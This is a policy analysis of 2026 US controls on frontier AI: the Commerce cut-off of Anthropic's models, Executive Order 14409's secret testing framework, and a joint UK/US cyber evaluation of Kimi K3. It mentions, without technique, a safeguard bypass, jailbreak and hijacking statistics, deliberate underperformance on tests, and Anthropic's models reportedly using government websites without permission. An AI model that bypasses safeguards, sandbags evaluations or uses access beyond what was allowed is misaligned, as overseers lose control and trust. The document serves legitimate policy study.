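Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic was never a party to the suit. The case therefore ended without a judgment on Commerce's reading of the law, and Commerce can send a similar letter again.

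### How serious the security concern was

Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic tested that claim by giving other models the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If the results are right, the order would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from getting the capabilities exposed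 by the reported bypass, because other models had them too.

These findings come from Anthropic, which was not a neutral source because it wanted its product back on sale and was preparing to list its shares. It had some outside support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, who signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. They called the models only an incremental advance on rivals, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The signatories were not neutral either, because their field had lost a useful tool.

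Anthropic also reports that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The claim comes from Anthropic's announcement, not from CAISI. If accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI when members asked who had done the analysis. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that worries officials. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

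The government's concern seems more justified if the reported bypass was an early sign that more serious ones would follow. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using attack skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expects that someone eventually will. An official could reasonably have wanted the narrow bypass fixed before anyone looked for a broader one.

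The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that, by the company's count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. The worldwide shutdown was probably unnecessary for this fix, since Anthropic could have trained the same filter with the model still online.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some observers suspected a different motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

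Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's conduct. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in late August. Lin found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. In a separate case a month later, a divided appeals court panel held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

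Lin found that one part of the administration had punished Anthropic for its views a few months before the Commerce letter, but that isn't evidence of what Lutnick intended in June. He acted under a different law, after a warning from a company that had invested heavily in Anthropic, and he lifted the controls within three weeks. On the day he partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, so officials were cautious about more than one developer.

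Some evidence also points towards unequal treatment. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic says it could reproduce the reported results. The old quarrel may have made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, but the evidence falls well short of proving that the security concern was a pretext.

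### Whether Britain asked for an exemption

Foreign governments learned of the order at the same time as everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that the ban had direct implications for defence. On 14 June, two days after the letter, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). He wanted Canada to build its own capacity and use more suppliers.

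According to several news reports, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, and his office lobbied the White House over the weekend after the order. The refusal is less well documented. An unnamed source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. An unnamed administration official told the New York Post that an exemption for any country, even a member of the G7 group of rich democracies, would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of the newspaper's story.

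Later events fit those accounts. The list of 26 June contained only American institutions, and Britain regained Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, officials had already indicated that any retreat would more likely apply globally than to one ally.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that same week. Delegates raised the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick at the opening dinner. A source told Reuters reporters Rose, Rinke and Payne that the partners could be countries or companies. The White House said it had an open line to its allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

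The public dispute was mild. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), a repost of a POLITICO report, describes a lunch at which leaders and AI executives discussed countering China and showed little sign of the tension over access. Singapore also responded calmly. When a member of parliament asked in July how the country would protect its access from further American restrictions, MDDI (2026), its digital ministry, began its answer by calling frontier models "helpful for specific use cases".

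### A cut-off without a demand

The order showed that the United States can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening, without a new law, a warning to allies or a court's permission. The threat became credible on 12 June to any government that had treated it as theoretical.

Influence over another state also means getting it to do something it would not otherwise have done, and Washington does not appear to have asked other states for anything. No report describes a condition that Britain, Canada or the EU could have met to get the models back. The negotiations were about Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic was the party that changed its behaviour. Kessler's later warning was also meant for companies. According to S&P Global, he said developers now knew his office could restrict the spread of their models if they avoided the voluntary testing scheme Trump had set up ten days before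 the order.

The closest thing to a foreign policy aim concerned China. Semafor reported that American officials worried about Mythos partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider. A government could act on that worry by, for example, requiring companies to drop their Chinese suppliers in order to get access. There is no public evidence that Washington did so in June.

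The episode may also have made future demands harder to enforce, because a foreign government that cannot tell what triggers a cut-off has little reason to change its policy to avoid one and more reason to find another supplier. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes "recurring flip-flopping" in how Washington controls frontier models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) sums up the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order undermined the administration's goal of getting other countries to adopt American AI.

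The order was also too broad to use against a particular country. It cut off American hospitals and software firms from Fable 5 as well as foreign ones, and the United States could not repeat that often without seriously harming its own economy. To put pressure on one government, it would need a developer to identify that country's users and disconnect only them. Anthropic could not do this in June, but a list of approved organisations, like the one Lutnick attached to his letter of 26 June, comes much closer to allowing it.

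## Executive Order 14409: American government testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order invited AI companies to show their strongest models to the government before releasing them. Participation is voluntary, and a separate clause says the order creates no licensing requirement. By the end of the month, OpenAI was holding back a new model at the government's request while officials approved its customers one by one.

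The order nearly failed. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The most prominent objection was that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China. Another was that a voluntary system could become a licensing regime. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised version that cut the government's access from 90 days to a maximum of 30.

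### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a procedure with four steps:

1. *Benchmark.* Agencies develop a classified way of testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold above which a model needs special handling.
2. *Designation.* The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
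3. *Government access.* The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. *Trusted partners.* The developer and the government choose which organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order sets no date or condition for general release.

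The work falls to several agencies, most of them concerned with security:

| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps lead the work on the benchmark and framework; its director designates covered models |
| Treasury | Helps lead the same work; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws and patches |
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Helps lead the same work; advises on designation; helps public bodies, rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools |
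| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the benchmark, framework and designation |
| NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency and the home of CAISI | Advises on the benchmark and framework |

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. A later clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with a designation has no remedy under the order itself. Tillipman adds that the NSA director can designate a model without a developer's request.

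The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although biology is the other main concern about frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. The order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. Major developers could decline to take part, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The review would also concentrate sensitive details about many models in federal systems, which could attract attackers.

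### How CAISI lost its central role

The government was already testing unreleased models. According to Tillipman, CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had worked under publicly announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government for AI testing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. This system was not fully open either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

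The order built on this arrangement but gave the most important decision to the NSA. The NSA director must consult other bodies about a designation, but NIST is not one of them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision.

About a week after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Tillipman, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the halt will last while agencies put the order into effect and that testing continues internally.

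In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

Involving the NSA makes sense because it specialises in advanced cyber operations and much of what the government knows about foreign hackers is classified. Tillipman accepts this, but argues that an agency well placed to judge a threat isn't necessarily the best one to run a standard that may decide which products sell. The change also affects foreign governments, which could read a CAISI report on an American model but cannot read a classified score unless Washington shares it.

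### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government began to select early users before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices, led by the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

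OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company as writing that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The administration then approved a broad launch, which took place on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It is unclear what officials learned in the two weeks between the releases.

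The White House met the August deadline for the framework but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials went through it with companies at staff-level meetings on 4 August, and companies that were not invited learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

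The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It wanted the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government sent 132 pages that month, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the main questions, despite an agreement with the group in September.

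The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post about the index, lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework and continued long after GPT-5.6 was on general sale. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director. The order gives the Director's office only an advisory role in designation, but in practice the office seems to have become an important gatekeeper.

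### New promises in the autumn

On 29 September Trump published a second set of commitments, an accord on AI safety practices signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the listed signatories. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

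The task force soon went beyond voluntary promises. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government websites without permission, the task force declared that companies must report and fix such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that in November the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI.

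In early December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX instead of xAI among the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that checks compliance. These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

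### Whether developers can refuse

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement already works like a licence, with the administration deciding what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Its evidence is that Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June, OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and the broad launch waited for the government's approval. A company that had seen Anthropic's models forced offline would have found it hard to treat the later request for limits as optional.

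The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, and some of its examples are hypothetical, such as a president who gives one party's campaign early access to a model. But Kessler's warning to companies that avoid the testing scheme supports its main point.

Tillipman argues that government purchasing could indirectly pressure developers to take part in the tests. An agency that buys AI can make participation a condition of bidding or give participants a better rating. Its contractors then have a reason to ask the same of the companies whose models they use, so the requirement can reach developers without federal contracts. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, developed similarly, beginning as guidance to agencies, then becoming a practical condition of selling to them, and later entering the law. However, Tillipman was making a forecast in June, and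 her examples of contract requirements come from other programmes.

The companies' statements partly support the word "voluntary". OpenAI described its limits as voluntary and contrasted them with Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). Within days of the signing, apparently before the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI said it would give the government early access, and Anthropic praised the order. Both companies also had commercial reasons to be agreeable, since they were already federal suppliers and taking part would give them a say in rules that did not yet exist.

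The order creates no legal duty to take part in testing, but the government can seriously harm a company that refuses, so taking part is less voluntary in practice than the text suggests. No developer has publicly tested this by declining a request and releasing its model anyway, so it is still unclear how the government would respond.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Developers can train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions they have seen. Published attack scenarios could also help criminals. Even Tillipman, who criticises the order, thinks the test questions should stay confidential. In the lawsuit the government went further, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". A foreign intelligence service might, for instance, use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to attack in order to steal access to a powerful model.

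Speed matters because the defenders' head start probably lasts only months, and Congress could easily spend longer than that on one bill. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model.

These arguments are strong for the test questions and detailed results. They are weaker for the framework, which officials have already shown to companies and which, judging by the order, mostly concerns procedure. They also do little to explain why the public cannot know the legal authority for the scheme. The only record the government identified on that question is a May draft of the order, which it withheld as confidential legal and presidential advice.

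### Proposals for a review body with a legal basis

Tillipman would give CAISI the central role again, with more money and a basis in statute. CAISI would publish a common testing method, which qualified outside assessors would use to run secure tests. The NSA would contribute what it knows about threats through a confidential annex but would no longer control the designation. Spreading the tests among several assessors would also prevent any one institution from getting early access to every powerful model. An institution with that access would be an attractive target for spies and for industry influence.

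The Center for American Progress focuses on the power to stop a release, and wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. The Congressional Research Service lists an older bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and presents mandatory testing as an option for Congress without recommending it. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on the development and release of frontier models could be verified and independently audited.

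A statute would correct the most obvious weakness of the current system, which is that nobody outside it can check how officials use their discretion. It would also turn an informal power over release into a lasting legal one. Foreign governments would gain some predictability because they could read the rules, but not necessarily any say in them.

### What the secret test means for other countries

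The NSA's threshold now helps determine when the rest of the world gets access to the leading American models. A covered model can go through a government test and then a period of restricted use before general release. A foreign bank that is not a trusted partner has to wait through both, and it cannot plan for the delay because it does not know which models the threshold will cover.

Allies do not know whether they can join the first group, since Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The order does not exclude them, but the users it mentions, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, are the kind of organisations an American official would think of first.

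The delay has so far been modest in the best-documented case. Most users waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, whereas ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5. A much longer delay would encourage customers to use Chinese models, whose developers do not need the NSA's approval. The threshold therefore gives Washington some control over timing, mainly for users who need the best cyber tools quickly, but much less control over what the world can eventually use.

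It is also unclear whether the framework covers open-weight models. Protect Democracy describes it as covering models whose code is not public, but according to Axios, officials and companies discussed open-source models at the August meetings, which Nvidia staff attended. Review before release would matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones because their release cannot be undone.

### Whether allies can run or recognise the tests

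The order's text does not forbid a developer from sharing an unreleased model with a foreign testing body. But the government's 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", which might include a foreign institute. A developer that learned its model's classified results might also not be free to share them abroad. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the effect on sharing with foreign governments among the questions that the unpublished framework leaves unanswered.

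According to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI before release. By 11 October it had reversed that decision. The report does not say whether the companies had complied or whether Britain had offered anything in return.

AISI was exposed to this pressure because it relies on cooperation from developers. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British policy. A British law could require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain. Developers would then have a legal reason to refuse an American request, although they might also launch later in Britain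 or not at all.

A more cooperative solution would be mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the work. This would save developers time and let allies see evidence before release. AISI and CAISI have some experience working together, having jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. The United Arab Emirates has asked to be included in the process, which also suggests interest in a more cooperative approach.

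The current American system makes it difficult for other governments to recognise its test results. They can hardly accept a pass mark that they are not allowed to know, and the benchmark would not measure biological risks. The White House's tighter control over CAISI could also make allies doubt that the results are independent. Tillipman's design would help with the secrecy, because British and American laboratories could use a published method to check that they were measuring the same thing. The two countries could then agree on the results without agreeing on a threshold. If Washington shared its score for a model, for example, Britain might accept the score and still require stronger safeguards before British hospitals used the model.

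## The British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model

On 23 July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published the results of a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released K3 a week earlier and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Once the weights were public, no government would be able to recall the model or choose who used it. The two institutes could still test it, but their results would give them influence only if companies and other states believed and acted on them.

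### The two tests

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of K3's hosting setup, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two of them.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model earns credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, which range from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The score is the share of all available milestones the model reaches, so it can score well without completing any attack.

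K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

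The second test was a 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview in April. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had managed six and seven. The steps require different amounts of work, as TechInformed points out, so step 17 is not necessarily halfway. If the average includes the completed attempt, the other nine reached only about step 15 on average.

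How far K3 trails depends on which models it is compared with. It had less than half the average score of the unnamed leaders, but was only about six points below Claude Opus 4.8, which was on general sale. The Opus 4.8 score comes from CAISI's report two weeks earlier, which listed ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. Comparing scores across the two reports is rough, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's report to 24% in the joint one, and neither report gives a reason.

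CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends judging a model against the tools attackers already have, in this case GLM-5.2. K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps on the network. The gain is smaller than the headlines about American models might suggest, but it came only a month after GLM-5.2's release.

### What zero of 41 and one of ten can establish

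K3's failure on all 41 flaws does not prove that it can never write an exploit of the most serious kind. If its true success rate on flaws like these were 9%, it would have about a 2% chance (0.91^41) of failing on all 41, so a rate that high is hard to reconcile with the result. But a 3% rate would produce 41 failures about 29% of the time, so the test does not rule it out.

Statisticians use the same reasoning to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that would contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The standard exact method for proportions, known as Clopper-Pearson, gives these ranges:

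| Result | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| K3, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0% to 9% |
| Leading closed models, same tasks | 20 of 41 on average | 33% to 65% |
| K3, full network attack | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| One leading closed model, same attack | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Another leading closed model, same attack | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The second row uses the average as if it were a single model's score of exactly 20. Even allowing for this simplification, the gap in arbitrary code execution is far too large to be due to chance.

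The network result is much weaker evidence. If K3 and the model with six completions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, or about 2% for the model with seven completions. Completions alone do not distinguish K3 from the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April, which finished three times in ten. The average number of steps, which uses more information from each attempt, puts K3 behind, at 17 compared with 22.

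One success in ten attempts shows that K3 can complete the attack, which may matter more to a defender than the exact rate. If the true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert someone.

The confidence intervals account only for the random error of a small sample, not for differences between the test and the real world. All 41 flaws were in one browser engine, V8, and the simulated network contained a deliberate route for an attacker. Testing K3 on a thousand more V8 flaws would greatly narrow the first interval but would reveal little about how the model would perform against a power station.

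### The effect of switching safeguards off

The institutes disabled the American closed models' system-level safeguards (the outer filters and monitoring) for the tests. In CAISI's similar test of GLM-5.2, the refusals that developers had trained into the models remained active. This kind of test suits a government worried about its side's lead or about a spy who gets past the filters.

The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, so an ordinary customer would get less from them than these scores imply. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. For a criminal with no special access, K3 may therefore be more useful than a stronger American model on tasks that K3 can do and the American model refuses. Woodward and Rogoyski note the same caveat about the comparison.

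CAISI tested this difference more directly with GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no obviously malicious wording. Because users can also remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, a determined attacker could get at least as much help as these results show.

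There is a smaller bias in the other direction. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with one target and plenty of time might make that effort.

### CAISI's earlier tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, including for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost and security.

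Later evaluations expressed the gap in months. CAISI gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. It estimates the model's chance of solving the task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds.

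DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it matched models released only two months earlier. In July 2026 CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a model from December 2025. CAISI could make only a rough comparison for K3, because K3's score came from ExploitBench alone.

The findings on cost and security changed over time. In 2025, one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost. By the spring of 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model of 2025 was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. It also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. By contrast,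 GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks, although it gave way sooner than American models to attacks tailored to it.

The measure of political content is the hardest to interpret. In 2025 CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones. The rates were low. One DeepSeek model repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

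Language made a larger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures come from a larger set of questions, so they are not comparable with DeepSeek's. They suggest that someone testing in English could easily miss most of the model's agreement with the party. CAISI's 2026 evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no political measure. This makes them narrower but easier to defend, since nobody has to decide which claims count as party narratives.

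### Whether a rival can be a fair examiner

Some Chinese commentators regard American assessments of this kind as a tool of competition. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by CNAS, an American think tank, with an introduction in which the editor argues that the alleged security threats are ultimately a way to lobby Washington to suppress China. CNAS had recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, so the editor's criticism applies to CAISI's work too.

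There is evidence of a commercial motive. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American business, and Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed price and near-frontier performance among the reasons American companies were adopting Chinese models, and found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. The American government therefore benefits when a test makes the cheaper Chinese models look weak or unsafe.

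The timing of the K3 test also had diplomatic value. Six days earlier, Xi Jinping had said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a week in which Washington and Beijing argued about whose models others should use.

CAISI's defence rests partly on its method. It committed to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, so it could not drop the ones where the Chinese model did well. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it was running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 correctly. And it published findings that did not help American companies, including V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

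The choice of benchmark explains much of the disagreement about the size of the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, the lowest on record. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI itself found GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%. Most leading models now answer nearly all of those questions correctly, so the test barely distinguishes them. On ExploitBench, the same two models were almost 36 points apart, so the average gap can be small even when the gap in hacking skill is large.

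AISI's separate work offers a partial check on CAISI's findings. Both bodies concluded that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, AISI by using 70 tasks of its own. On simulated networks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI put the leading open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Because AISI is a close partner of CAISI, its agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by a laboratory with no stake in the contest. Moonshot has since released K3's weights, and ExploitBench is public, so sceptics can repeat that part of the test.

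The charge of bias is more persuasive when it concerns what CAISI publishes. CAISI reportedly halted its public reports in June, yet its report on GLM-5.2 and the joint report on K3 both appeared in July. The K3 report gave results for named Chinese models and averages for unnamed American ones. Each figure may be correct, but a foreign buyer who relied on these publications would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

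### How test methods spread

CAISI ran its GLM-5.2 evaluation in Inspect, AISI's testing framework, and rebuilt ExploitBench to work in it. The K3 test also used AISI's simulated network. A smaller institute that uses these tools saves months of work and also adopts AISI's decisions about how many attempts a model gets, how much text it may process and what counts as success.

Such decisions can change results. When CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%. A buyer who sees only the final score cannot notice this. The effect would be greater if scores decided sales. According to NIST, CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

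So far, test results have rarely forced developers to change anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and other evaluators. Of 179 findings of significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Policymakers took up 40 of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so, which the study could not count.

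In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its next model after K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Britain and the United States would have wanted a change in this direction, but the timing alone does not show that the July test caused it, because fears about AI-powered attacks were growing everywhere.

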